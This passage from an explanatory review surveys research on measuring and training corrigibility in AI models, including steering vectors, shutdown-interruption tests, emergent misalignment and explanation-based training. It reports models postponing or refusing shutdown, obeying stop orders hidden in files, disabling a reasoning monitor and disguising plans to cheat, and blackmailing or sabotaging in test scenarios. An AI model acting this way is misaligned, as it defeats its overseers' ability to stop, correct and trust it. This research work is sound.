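In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), people agreed with 94.4% of the judge's labels of deception, and the judge caught 88.9% of the responses that people called deceptive. These figures exclude cases that people marked as unclear. The researchers also gave the same written instructions to three other recent models and had them judge 600 responses. The three models agreed with the first judge on 81.7%, 80.2% and 69.5% of the responses. The disagreements do not show which judge was wrong, because the 600 responses had no established right answers. But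 a developer who switched judges could change a large share of the labels even while using the same definition.

Judges also have more trouble when the label depends on a long series of actions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared judges with human annotators on 200 runs by coding agents. The judges agreed strongly with people about concrete violations, such as reading files the agent should not have read or using up its resources. They had trouble deciding whether an agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking its actions through a long log and working out their combined result. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a similar weakness in probes, which have trouble with long texts and conversations of many turns.

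This is a serious limitation for corrigibility. A judge could easily see that a robot had disabled its off switch, but would find it much harder to see that fifty harmless-looking changes to a house had together left the owner unable to repair the robot.

A better description can fix some mistakes. The judge in *AgentAbstain* (2026) had to decide whether an agent had held back from a problematic action. At first, it did not count agents that blocked the problematic step but finished the safe parts of the task. After the researchers told it to count them, the final judge differed from the human majority on only 4 of 200 responses. The researchers could correct the judge because they had noticed the problem and knew which answer they wanted, but nobody has such an answer yet for Prince at gunpoint.

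*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) used a language model as a judge to rate "incorrigibility" from 0 to 10, based on a one-sentence definition. The definition covers a model that resists changes to its goals or preferences and keeps its original objective under pressure. It does not mention hiding mistakes, deceiving a principal or building successors. A judge that applied it literally would not rate the household robot that deleted the record of the broken vase as incorrigible, because nobody had asked it to change its goals.

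## What happens when models are trained on examples of corrigible behavior?

A classifier that recognizes corrigible behavior does not by itself make an AI behave corrigibly. Researchers have also used labeled examples to change how a model behaves, mainly by fine-tuning it (training it further on the examples) or by adjusting its activations while it writes, without changing its weights. Most of these experiments use questions from a collection that Ethan Perez and coworkers published in 2022.

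### Asking a model for its consent

A typical corrigibility question in this collection proposes a change to the model and offers two answers. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reproduces one that tells the model people would like it to use more slang and less formal language, then asks whether it consents. The answer that gives consent is labeled "corrigible".

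The questions come in three versions, named after the common goal of making AI assistants helpful, honest and harmless (HHH). In the "more HHH" version, the proposed change would make the model better by that standard. In the "less HHH" version it would make the model worse, and in the "neutral HHH" version, which includes the question about slang, it would do neither.

Comparing a model's answers across the versions could help distinguish corrigibility from other motives. A model that cares about honesty has its own reason to accept a change that makes it more honest and to reject one that makes it less honest, while a model that leaves such decisions to its principal would accept both. But the main experiments each use only one version, so this comparison isn't possible with them.

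The data also have practical problems. Panickssery and colleagues had only 340 corrigibility questions and kept 50 of them for testing. A related dataset from the same collection has a misleading name, "survival instinct". In their experiments on this dataset, models got the highest score for being comfortable with being turned off, and strengthening the "survival instinct" led a model to say that it would not resist being unplugged.

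A more basic problem is that the questions measure only stated agreement. The model cannot prevent the change, so it gives up nothing by consenting. A model following the obedience, approval or control rule from the household cases would say yes to more slang. The slang question also does not specify who is asking, so a model that consents might do so only when its principal asks, or when anyone does. And asking for consent implies that the model may refuse, whereas people who want corrigible AI mostly want to be able to change a model whether or not it agrees.

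### Adding a direction to a model's activations

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to make some behavior more or less likely. Panickssery and colleagues compute one from pairs of texts that are identical except for the answer at the end. They give the model a question followed by the letter of the corrigible answer and record its activations at that letter. They do the same with the other answer and subtract the second list from the first. The steering vector for a layer L of the model is the average of these differences:

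v = average of [a(question, corrigible answer) − a(question, other answer)]

Here a stands for the activations at layer L. Suppose the model had only two activations, one that rises when it consents and one that rises when the answer is "A" instead of "B". Subtracting the activations for the other answer from those for the corrigible answer might give (3, 2) on a question where the corrigible answer is A, and (3, −2) on one where it is B. The average of these differences is (3, 0), so the effect of the letter cancels out and the effect of consenting remains. If a is (1, 1) on a new question, adding this average vector gives (4, 1) and subtracting it gives (−2, 1). Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but the arithmetic is the same.

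Panickssery and colleagues tested this method on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat and compared it with fine-tuning on the same questions. To get free-text answers, they removed the two answer options from the test questions. They then had GPT-4 rate each reply from 0 to 10 for willingness to accept correction.

| Treatment | Average probability of the corrigible option | Rating of free-text answers |
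|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 2.82 |
| Vector subtracted | 0.20 | 2.30 |
| Vector added | 0.91 | 4.70 |
| Fine-tuning on corrigible answers | 0.93 | 6.49 |
| Fine-tuning on corrigible answers, vector added | 0.95 | 7.28 |
| Fine-tuning on the opposite answers | 0.19 | 1.60 |

The model was fine-tuned only on choosing a letter, but its full-sentence answers also became more accepting of changes. It did generalize from labeled examples of corrigibility, though modestly. However, the free-text questions covered the same sort of proposals as the training questions, so the test changed little besides the form of the answer.

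Fine-tuning does not always produce the trained behavior, even on new multiple-choice questions. When Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned the same model to be sycophantic, it gave the sycophantic answer to only 44% of new multiple-choice questions, and its sycophancy rating on free-text answers fell from 0.58 to zero. Steering raised that rating, but only to 1.26.

Averages can also hide cases in which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of steering on each question in 40 sets, using two models. For several sets, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half the questions. The neutral corrigibility set was one of the better ones, with a fairly strong typical effect, but the effect still varied a lot between questions.

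Some of the variation came from the answer letters. Tan and colleagues had made the corrigible answer A as often as B, but the corrigibility vector still worked better when that answer was B. In the example with two activations, balancing the letters removes the letter from the vector, but the model can still respond more strongly to the vector when the corrigible answer has a particular letter.

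Tan and colleagues then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior, to test whether the vectors still worked under a different prompt. Vectors that worked well with the original prompt mostly worked with the new ones, with a correlation of 0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5. They transferred less well when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two prompts. This matters for corrigibility because people would most want a vector to work when the model would otherwise resist them.

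### Stronger vectors and curved paths

Later methods change the model's answers much more. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) steers a model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. A head's "query" determines which earlier words it draws on, and "values" determine what it takes from them. DISCO adds one vector to the queries and another to the values, so engineers can steer the queries strongly without steering the values so strongly that the text becomes incoherent.

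Torop and colleagues had GPT-4o rate answers from 1 to 4 for how strongly they showed the labeled behavior. The average for Llama 3.1 8B was 1.94 without steering, 2.78 with the older method and 3.49 with DISCO. For Gemma 2 9B, the averages were 1.56, 2.45 and 3.61. DISCO could also steer the models away from the behavior, which lowered the averages to 1.33 for Llama and 1.13 for Gemma.

The high scores may not be good news. These questions came from the "less HHH" version, so a high score meant that the model welcomed changes that would make it less helpful, honest or harmless. Some of these changes are mild, such as valuing creativity over exact accuracy, while others are more hostile. Torop and colleagues say that reducing this behavior can be important. A developer who wants an AI to accept every correction and one who wants an AI to stay honest could therefore draw opposite conclusions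 from the same score.

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) doubt that a single straight direction can represent every behavior. Their method maps activations into a space where a straight step corresponds to a curved path through the original activations. They also used a language model to write a much larger set of questions, with 8,000 to 10,000 conversations for each behavior. On the small model Phi-3.5-mini, curved steering raised the probability of the corrigible answer by as much as 93.4 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for straight steering. On Llama 3.2 1B, however, curved steering raised it by 17 points and straight steering by 21.

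Raval and colleagues sorted the Llama model's activations for non-corrigible answers into clusters. The best direction toward corrigible answers differed from cluster to cluster, and all were far from the overall average. If this held widely, it would fit better with the idea that corrigibility is a family of behaviors than with the idea that it has a simple core. But the clusters might reflect the topics of the questions or patterns in how the model that generated them writes, and a model with a billion parameters may lack a concept that larger models have. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 sets of questions and also found that for many behaviors the differences between paired answers point in scattered directions.

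Steering can also reduce a model's general ability. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, looked for the strongest steering that was useful and kept losses on three tests of general ability within a fixed limit. The study covered 56 combinations: four models and seven behaviors, including corrigibility, with each behavior steered in both directions. With a limit of one percentage point, the best choice in 32 combinations was not to steer, and only nine of the other 24 still met both requirements on new questions. With a limit of three points, 40 out of 55 did. Even then, scores on a set of math problems outside the three tests fell by about 10 points on average, although most of the individual declines were too uncertain to count.

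Raj's results give some reason to trust the vectors, because random directions of the same size had almost no effect on the target behavior. But success on multiple-choice questions did not always carry over to free text. Steering in either direction made models hallucinate slightly more, and steering toward refusal did not increase refusals. Raj did not test corrigibility in free text. None of the steering studies checked whether models that became more willing to consent to changes also became more willing to stop when somebody interrupted their work.

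### A training plan

Researchers could instead fine-tune a model on stories about corrigible agents. These stories cover far more than consent. Potham and Harms propose this as one of several ways to make corrigibility a model's only overriding goal. They would write some examples themselves and have language models generate more, then train models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters to see whether the behavior persists in larger models.

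Potham and Harms's sample examples replace "corrigible" with an invented word, "anapartistic", because models already associate "corrigibility" with ideas the researchers consider distracting, such as ethical reasoning and balancing the interests of several groups. Each story ends with the question of whether the agent was anapartistic, followed by "true" or "false" and sometimes a short reason. In one story labeled "true", an agent finds a refrigerator door open and closes it, because its principal could easily warm the food up again but could not undo spoilage. The agent then tells the principal, in case there was a reason to leave the door open.

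Using the new word makes the training more like a test of learning from examples, because the model cannot rely on what it has read about the old word. It also discards some prior knowledge that might have helped the model find the right concept. The reasons given with some of the labels reduce this problem, but with them, success would not be due to the labels alone.

Another method in the plan would reward a model according to a formal measure of corrigibility, for which Potham and Harms cite Harms's earlier work. Harms has since withdrawn his formula. Anyone who had used it as the reward would have trained a model to pursue the wrong goal, and a more capable model would probably have pursued that goal more effectively.

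In October 2025, Harms said that his proposal had received essentially no empirical testing, and no published experiment appears to have tested it since. *Corrigibility Transformation* reports corrigible behavior in language models, but that behavior came from instructions in the prompt rather than from training on labeled examples. So there is still no direct evidence of what a large, modern model would learn from a few thousand varied stories like these.

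### Telling a working agent to stop

Some evidence about behavior comes from models trained in other ways. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models using recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks. It cut each recording at some point, inserted a request to stop, and had the model continue from there. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or use a tool to check whether the request carried the trusted operator's digital signature.

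Biyani and colleagues took 50 tasks from each of three sources: software bugs, command-line problems and real conversations between developers and coding assistants. They used six versions of the request and ten points of interruption, and ran 63,000 tests in total. The models failed to stop in 0.8% of the bug tests, 3.6% of the command-line tests and 1.4% of the conversation tests.

These rates are low, but they depended heavily on whether the model could check who was asking. Biyani and colleagues also ran the test without any signature or trusted operator. In a separate test, they hid a request to stop inside a file or database result that the agent had to read. Nobody with authority over the agent had sent that request, so the right response was to ignore it. The table shows the results for command-line tasks:

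| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped because of a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

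Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always stopped when it should have, but it also stopped for most of the hidden requests, as a model following the obedience rule would. Qwen 3.8 ignored every hidden request, but it also ignored nearly half of the real ones when there was no signature. A test that used only real requests would rank Gemini far above Qwen and would not reveal Gemini's weakness. Each model received only 32 hidden requests, all with the same wording, so the rates are rough.

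Fable 5 did best when it could check signatures. Without them, it failed to stop almost a quarter of the time, perhaps more because it was unsure who was asking than because it was unwilling to stop. This is a reason to be careful with shutdown tests that give a model no way to tell its operator from an impostor.

How often models obeyed also depended on the stated reason for the shutdown. In one version of the request, the reason was that a human overseer wanted an emergency halt. In another, it was that the agent had used 95% of its budget of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Both versions ordered the agent to stop all activity and terminate immediately. Without signatures, models failed to obey the overseer's request in 0.9% of bug tests and 3.1% of command-line tests, compared with 20.6% and 31.1% for the budget warning. Kimi K3 responded to one budget warning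 by deciding to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

Identifying the sender did not always solve the problem either. In the tests based on real conversations, about 61% of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. In a bug test, Kimi K3 confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted its finished repair. A human employee might do the same, and many operators would not mind, but an agent that postpones shutdown whenever it has something useful left to do has the motive that worried Soares and colleagues in 2015.

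Some of the recorded failures are less serious than they sound. In the tests based on real conversations, the model agreed to stop but selected the action for postponing in 18.5% of the failures whose reasons the researchers classified. In the bug tests, about half of the failures had no explanation, so it is hard to know what went wrong.

The models may also have noticed they were being tested. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average estimate was above 0.94 for bug and command-line tests, but 0.79 for tests built from real conversations, about the same as for genuine transcripts. The tests also begin only once a request has arrived, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score.

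### Narrow examples with broad effects

Fine-tuning can change behavior that has little to do with the examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and coworkers fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in many other ways. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley and coworkers later found that training on outdated bird names could make a model act as if it were in the nineteenth century.

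Such effects can also come from ordinary-looking data that nobody designed to produce them. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of examples about business skills that Anthropic had used to train Claude Opus 4.7. The examples turned out to make the model more dishonest. Ye and colleagues also produced thousands of small datasets that made models more likely to show one of eight behaviors, including resistance to shutdown. Many of these datasets looked like ordinary training material.

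Machine learning researchers were poor at predicting these effects from the examples. Ye and colleagues showed them 64 of the datasets and asked them to pick a behavior that each dataset would cause. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, which was that high because many datasets caused several behaviors. A leading language model was right 86% of the time. Anthropic also reported in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

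Training on about two thirds of the 64 datasets increased the model's resistance to shutdown, although Ye and colleagues had selected only eight of them for that purpose. The original model often answered questions about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals, and they suspect that resistance rose because training on almost anything made the model more willing to engage with these questions. The effects were also often small, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. Still, anyone who fine-tunes a model for corrigibility would need to compare its answers about shutdown with those of a model fine-tuned on unrelated examples, or they could mistake a general change in style for a change in disposition.

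The broad effects of fine-tuning could also help make a model corrigible. According to one explanation, a language model learns to play many characters from human writing, and fine-tuning makes some of them more likely to appear. Training on insecure code would then make a careless or malicious character more likely. Training on examples of an assistant that reports its own mistakes and welcomes correction might lead the model to play a character who does so even in situations the examples never covered. Labelers would not have to foresee every case, because the model would already have learned how such a character behaves.

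The fine-tuned Llama 2's free-text answers are at least consistent with this hopeful idea. But human writing contains several characters who would fit most examples of corrigibility. One is the loyal servant who obeys whoever gives the orders. Another is the pupil who defers to a mentor until he knows better, the habit Gillen warned about. The labeler has the same difficulty selecting among characters as among rules, though there may be fewer plausible characters.

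### Refusal and deference

Developers also train chat models on many examples in which the right response is to refuse. The refusal set of Panickssery and colleagues includes an example of this kind, in which a question asks how to plagiarize an essay without detection and the answer labeled "refusal" declines to help. But one of Potham and Harms's examples is Harms's story about the pamphlet denying the Holocaust, in which the agent's refusal to write it is labeled "false", meaning not anapartistic. A developer who combined the two kinds of data would reward and punish much the same behavior.

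A model that learns to refuse whatever it expects to cause harm might also refuse correction. If its developers want to retrain it to be less cautious, and it expects the result to be harmful, it would refuse the retraining under the same rule. This could explain the low scores of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 on the "less HHH" questions before steering, but the scores are weak evidence because Torop and colleagues did not give the same models the neutral questions for comparison.

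Developers could try to separate refusing a task from resisting a correction. They might label a refusal to write the pamphlet as corrigible if the model refuses openly, lets its developers retrain it to write such pamphlets, and shuts down if they tell it to. Hudson's narrow definition allows this, but Harms's does not, as the case of Ink and the puppy shows. For some tasks, refusing and resisting are also hard to separate. If developers ask a model to help write the training data for its replacement, a refusal could slow down the correction itself.

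The conflict also depends on who counts as the principal. Potham and Harms suggest training a model to be corrigible and then having its principal tell it to be helpful, harmless and honest with the public. The model would then be following its principal's instructions when it refused a stranger's harmful request. They would test whether the model refuses for this reason by having the principal give a new order that conflicts with the old ones. A model that had learned deference should change its behavior, but one that had learned to refuse for its own reasons might not.

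A plan to make deference a model's only goal does not deal with a principal who wants to do harm. Potham and Harms recommend legal accountability, audits and technical limits that would block certain actions whatever the principal commands. The plan therefore relies on other safeguards for some of the protection that developers now expect from the model's refusals.

Training a model to distrust strangers creates a similar conflict. An agent should ignore commands hidden in a file, and a request to stop may be one of them. In the command-line tests by Biyani and colleagues that offered a signature check, the model described the shutdown request as suspicious in 38.6% of the failures. Most of these failures came from Qwen 3.8, which seldom used the check. More examples of obeying shutdown orders would probably make such a model obey hidden ones too, while more examples of ignoring suspicious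 commands could make it ignore its operator. To teach the difference, labelers would need pairs of examples that differ only in who sent the order.

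## What can be added to labeled examples to reduce the guesswork?

Labelers must know that the sender of an order matters before they can write pairs of examples that differ only in the sender. When nobody has thought of a difference, the learner's inductive bias determines how the learner treats it. Researchers have proposed several ways to rely less on this bias. The learner can ask about cases its examples don't settle, trainers can explain the reasons behind the labels, engineers can choose a narrower or more exact target, and testers can search for cases the learner gets wrong.

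### Learners that may answer "I don't know"

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues want a learner that detects when its examples don't settle how to label a new case, and refers the case to a person. They call this problem inductive ambiguity identification and introduce it with an old story that may not be true. In the story, the US Army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it did suspiciously well. Researchers then noticed that every picture of a Soviet tank came from a sunny day and every picture of an American tank from a cloudy one, so the network had only learned to detect brightness. A better classifier would have detected that its examples included no Soviet tanks under clouds.

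Neural networks don't do this by default, and are often very confident when they are wrong. An alternative learner keeps every rule that still fits the labels and answers only when all of these rules agree. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", and a person supplies the label. Computer scientists call this KWIK learning, for "Knows What It Knows". Its guarantee, unlike the PAC guarantee, does not assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases.

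Suppose the household robot has seen the eight labeled cases and is considering the obedience, approval and control rules. The table shows how it would respond to each of three new cases if that case came first, and how it would respond if nobody had included the control rule.

| New case | Obedience rule | Approval rule | Control rule | Learner with all three rules | Learner without the control rule |
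|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guest orders the robot to lock the owner out of its settings, and it does. | Corrigible | Not corrigible | Not corrigible | Asks | Asks |
| The owner tells it to stop bandaging a child's cut, and it stops. | Corrigible | Not corrigible | Corrigible | Asks | Asks |
| It writes a smooth weekly summary that omits a fault. | Corrigible | Corrigible | Not corrigible | Asks | Answers "corrigible" |

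The learner with all three rules needs at most two more labels, because it asks for a label only when its rules disagree, and each answer eliminates at least one of them. The other learner gets the summary wrong without asking for a label, because its two rules make the same mistake. The KWIK guarantee holds only if one of the learner's rules is correct, and Taylor and colleagues consider this assumption a serious limitation. A variant that relaxes it can need exponentially many labels, even for simple rules.

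A learner that never guesses may also ask far too often. In the ten-feature example, a good teacher needed only five examples to pick out one conjunction from 59,049. But if the cases arrive in an unlucky order, a KWIK learner will ask about all 896 cases that lack at least one of the three important features, because each new case could still be corrigible under some conjunction that fits every label so far.

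Efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple kinds of rules, and Taylor and colleagues left open how to extend them to neural networks. Training several output heads to rely on different features, as in the bird experiment, is a practical substitute, but it doesn't guarantee that any head will learn the right rule.

### Conservative concepts

The same idea can limit what an agent does. Suppose a machine has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and now has to make a screwdriver. If its concept of a screwdriver is too simple, it may make an extremely tiny one because that is cheaper to make. If its concept is too narrow, it may accept only the 10,000 screwdrivers it has seen and be unable to make another. Taylor and colleagues want a concept between these two, which they call a conservative concept. They suggest it could include whatever the learner considers unambiguously positive.

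A robot with a conservative concept of corrigibility would take only actions that all its remaining rules classify as corrigible. It would decline to design a successor that its owner could not understand, provided at least one rule classified doing so as incorrigible. This seems a sensible precaution for a robot that can safely do nothing. It does not help Cora when Prince orders her at gunpoint to shut down, because it is doubtful whether obeying, refusing or waiting would be corrigible. Taylor and colleagues were unsure what counts as a reasonable conservative concept.

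### Who teaches the agent to ask?

An agent that consults its principal when unsure is already partly corrigible. It has to identify the right person to ask, describe the case fairly, wait for the answer, and accept it even when it conflicts with its preferences. Teaching this behavior through labeled examples brings back the original problem, because several rules about asking will fit the examples. For example, "ask when unsure" and "ask when the owner would notice if you didn't" produce the same behavior in any home where the owner pays attention.

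Engineers can avoid part of this regress by programming the agent to ask. A KWIK learner does not have to learn when to ask, because its algorithm compares the rules and asks whenever they disagree. But this works only if the algorithm controls what the agent does. A language model that chooses all its actions with one learned policy has no separate algorithm that makes it stop and ask.

Specifying what the agent should ask, and how, is harder. Taylor and colleagues consider giving an agent the sole goal of doing what a trusted human would have done after some time to think. They point out that the definition would have to rule out operating on the human's brain to find out. Less drastically, an agent might ask its owner for approval at three in the morning, when she is tired enough to agree to anything.

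The owner also needs enough information to answer well. Christiano suggested that an agent could submit a report with each action to help its overseer judge the action. For instance, an AI that writes novels could list the works it had copied from. That would expose plagiarism, but only because somebody had thought of plagiarism beforehand. Taylor and colleagues did not know what kind of report would also reveal an offense that nobody had considered.

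### Explaining the labels

A labeler who marks a robot "not corrigible" for obeying a guest could add that the owner must remain able to change the robot. That explanation is evidence against the rule that corrigibility means obedience in many situations besides the labeled one.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether explanations can determine which rule a model learns when several rules fit its examples. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents explaining the same preferences about cheese. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to valuing affordable things, and the other's attributed them to valuing American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie, for example. The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while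 the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese conversations.

They also tried this on behavior closer to corrigibility. In their tests, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. The examples used in training were only short conversations, but the documents explained why a model should not cling to its own existence or goals. The table shows how often the models misbehaved:

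| Model | Before this training | Examples with written reasoning | Documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The middle column imitates only one stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that teaches a model to reason about a written policy before it answers. With many more examples, Qwen 3 also reached almost zero without the documents, so their main benefit for that model may be that it needs fewer examples. The tests were also more familiar than they look, because the documents had dealt directly with self-preservation, even though the situations were new.

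Developers disagree about how much to explain. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, sets a few absolute limits but relies mostly on judgment, partly because rules may not cover every situation. It gives reasons because Anthropic wants Claude to understand them and "ideally agree".

In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how adding reasoning to training examples affected Claude Sonnet 4's behavior. They tested the model in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar opportunities reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, misbehavior fell to about 3%. To produce this reasoning, the researchers instructed the model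 to be open, respect rules and leave final decisions to humans, then removed the instructions before training.

In an even more efficient set of examples, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight and asked for advice, and the AI gave a thoughtful answer. About 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the similar situations. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote them to fit the constitution, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

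In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) put similar training into small add-ons for a model. The add-ons made models better at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful behavior, although the training contained no such attempts. This is good evidence that explanations affect how models behave in unfamiliar cases, but a model that resists a stranger's tricks may not accept correction from its principals.

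Reasons may be a fragile basis for deference. A model that accepts correction because it agrees with the arguments might stop when it meets a better argument, like Gillen's pupil who outgrows his mentor. In a reasoning sample published by Kutasov and colleagues, a trained model decides against blackmail partly because the chief executive had approved its replacement and the company had followed a proper process. The conclusion is sensible, but the model reached it by judging for itself whether the replacement was legitimate, and it might resist a replacement that it judged illegitimate.

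However, Li and colleagues found that models trained on rules without explanations also sometimes reinterpreted their safety policies to justify harmful actions. For Qwen 2.5, adding explanations reduced the rate of this from 20% to 2%, while adding more detailed rules reduced it only to 12%. A harder test would be whether the model still accepts correction after being given a strong new argument against deferring.

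Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models on September 14, 2026. *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) gives its guiding idea as "people matter more than AI". *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reported that models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than get around the rules. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) described the 37-page draft as a guide for models developed in 2027 and later. Microsoft had not yet used it in training, so nobody has measured whether it works.

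Trainers can also tell a model about the person who supplied the labels. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, trained a model to check addition problems, with rewards that often favored agreeing with a user's wrong answer. Each problem came with a note describing how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When tested with a note describing a strict evaluator, a kind of note it had never seen in training, the model accepted 22% of wrong answers, compared with 48% for a model trained without notes. Results varied a lot, and three of the nine training runs did not produce the effect. For corrigibility, a similar note might record that a labeler was in a hurry or had seen only the robot's own account of events.

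### Making refusal pointless

Engineers can also try to teach a narrower form of corrigibility, such as Hudson's version, which covers only changes sent through designated channels. *Corrigibility Transformation* illustrates this version with an agent that must reach a target in a simple grid. The direct path crosses a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown order, and a button off the path disables the tile.

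Suppose reaching the target is worth 10 points, the tile orders a shutdown half the time, and the detour to the button costs one point:

| Plan | Value under the original goal | Value after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly and refuse any shutdown order | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly and accept any shutdown order | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first and refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first and accept | 9 | 9.1 |

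Under the original goal, the agent goes directly and refuses to shut down. If its makers forbid refusal, it presses the button first, because 9 is better than 5. If they reward shutdown generously instead, it goes back over the tile until it gets an order.

Hudson's solution lets the agent refuse any order at no cost, which makes the detour a waste of time, and rewards acceptance as if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus:

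reward = Q(s, a₀) + δ × (1 if the agent accepts updates, 0 if it refuses)

Here s is the current situation, and a₀ is the agent's chosen action combined with refusing updates. Q is the total future reward the agent would expect from a₀ under its original goal, and δ is the bonus, which is 0.1 in the table. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses and cares only about immediate reward. It therefore loses nothing from a later shutdown and has no reason to provoke one.

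Hudson tested this in a grid with two kinds of shutdown tile, only one of which was an official shutdown channel. The transformed agents mostly did what Hudson intended, disabling the unofficial tile and leaving the official one alone. Agents trained in four other ways almost never did this. In a second game, large rewards for accepting updates worked about as well as the transformation overall. But agents trained with those rewards often ignored ripe fruit next to them and went after fruit that would get them updated.

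Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models had information that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, compared with 1% when the prompt gave them the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning also fell, from 17% to almost zero. With that goal, the models were corrigible in Hudson's narrow sense, but they still planned to cheat in about 92% of cases.

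Hudson notes that the transformation does not discourage actions that prevent an update when the robot gives up nothing by taking them. Leaving a fault out of the weekly summary is one such action, and it may keep the owner from ever sending a correction. Hudson's extension to successors is also limited because it assumes that someone has already identified which actions create incorrigible agents.

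The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between earlier and later shutdown. Such an agent has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. For example, a robot would prefer cleaning three rooms by noon to cleaning two by noon, but would have no preference between either of these and cleaning six by evening. It would therefore have no reason to spend effort disabling its off switch to gain time. Thornley and coworkers have trained simple agents of this kind in grids by reducing their reward when they repeatedly chose the same running time.

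Hudson objects that this method can reduce performance and does not guarantee corrigibility. Suppose a shutdown order at noon has a one in a thousand chance of failing. When the agent compares outcomes in which it is still running in the evening, it ignores how unlikely they are, so it may prepare for the evening as if it were certain to be running.

### What Nayebi's theorem guarantees

Nayebi's design uses five scores and ranks deference first, with large gaps between the scores' weights to enforce the ranking. In the basic version, the agent can act immediately, propose an action and wait for approval, or turn itself off. The deference score rewards waiting, so the best policy is to ask for approval every time.

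Nayebi proves that this still works approximately if the agent learns the scores with small errors. For a single round:

chance of failure ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × model error)

A failure means the agent acts without approval, turns itself off, lies, or has an impact that the low-impact score penalizes. The three Δs are safety margins that depend on the weights. For example, weights of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 1 can give margins of 2, 6 and 2. With these margins, if both errors are 0.02, the chance of failure is at most about 1.17 × 0.1, or 12%.

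The model error here is the largest error in the agent's total score over every possible history. Nayebi's abstract describes the theorem in terms of mean-squared error, which is a much weaker condition. If a learned score is off by 1 in one history out of a million and right in all the others, its mean-squared error is one in a million, but its largest error is 1. With the margins above, the formula then gives no useful limit. Engineers can use labeled examples mostly to estimate average error, but an agent searching for high scores may find the worst errors.

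The version for many rounds is weaker still. Let γ be how much the agent values a reward one round later, relative to the same reward now. The theorem requires every safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the combined weights. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and the combined weights are more than 4.5 times the fourth weight, so the requirement can be met only if γ is below 0.1. An agent with so low a γ is extremely shortsighted.

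With γ that low, the upper bound on the chance of failure includes a factor that grows more than tenfold with each additional round and exceeds a billion for ten rounds. A real agent might fail much less often than this bound allows, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing about long tasks unless the errors are extremely small. Nayebi also does not settle how to learn the five scores well, and does not present the result as a ready solution for current language models.

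### Which corrections count?

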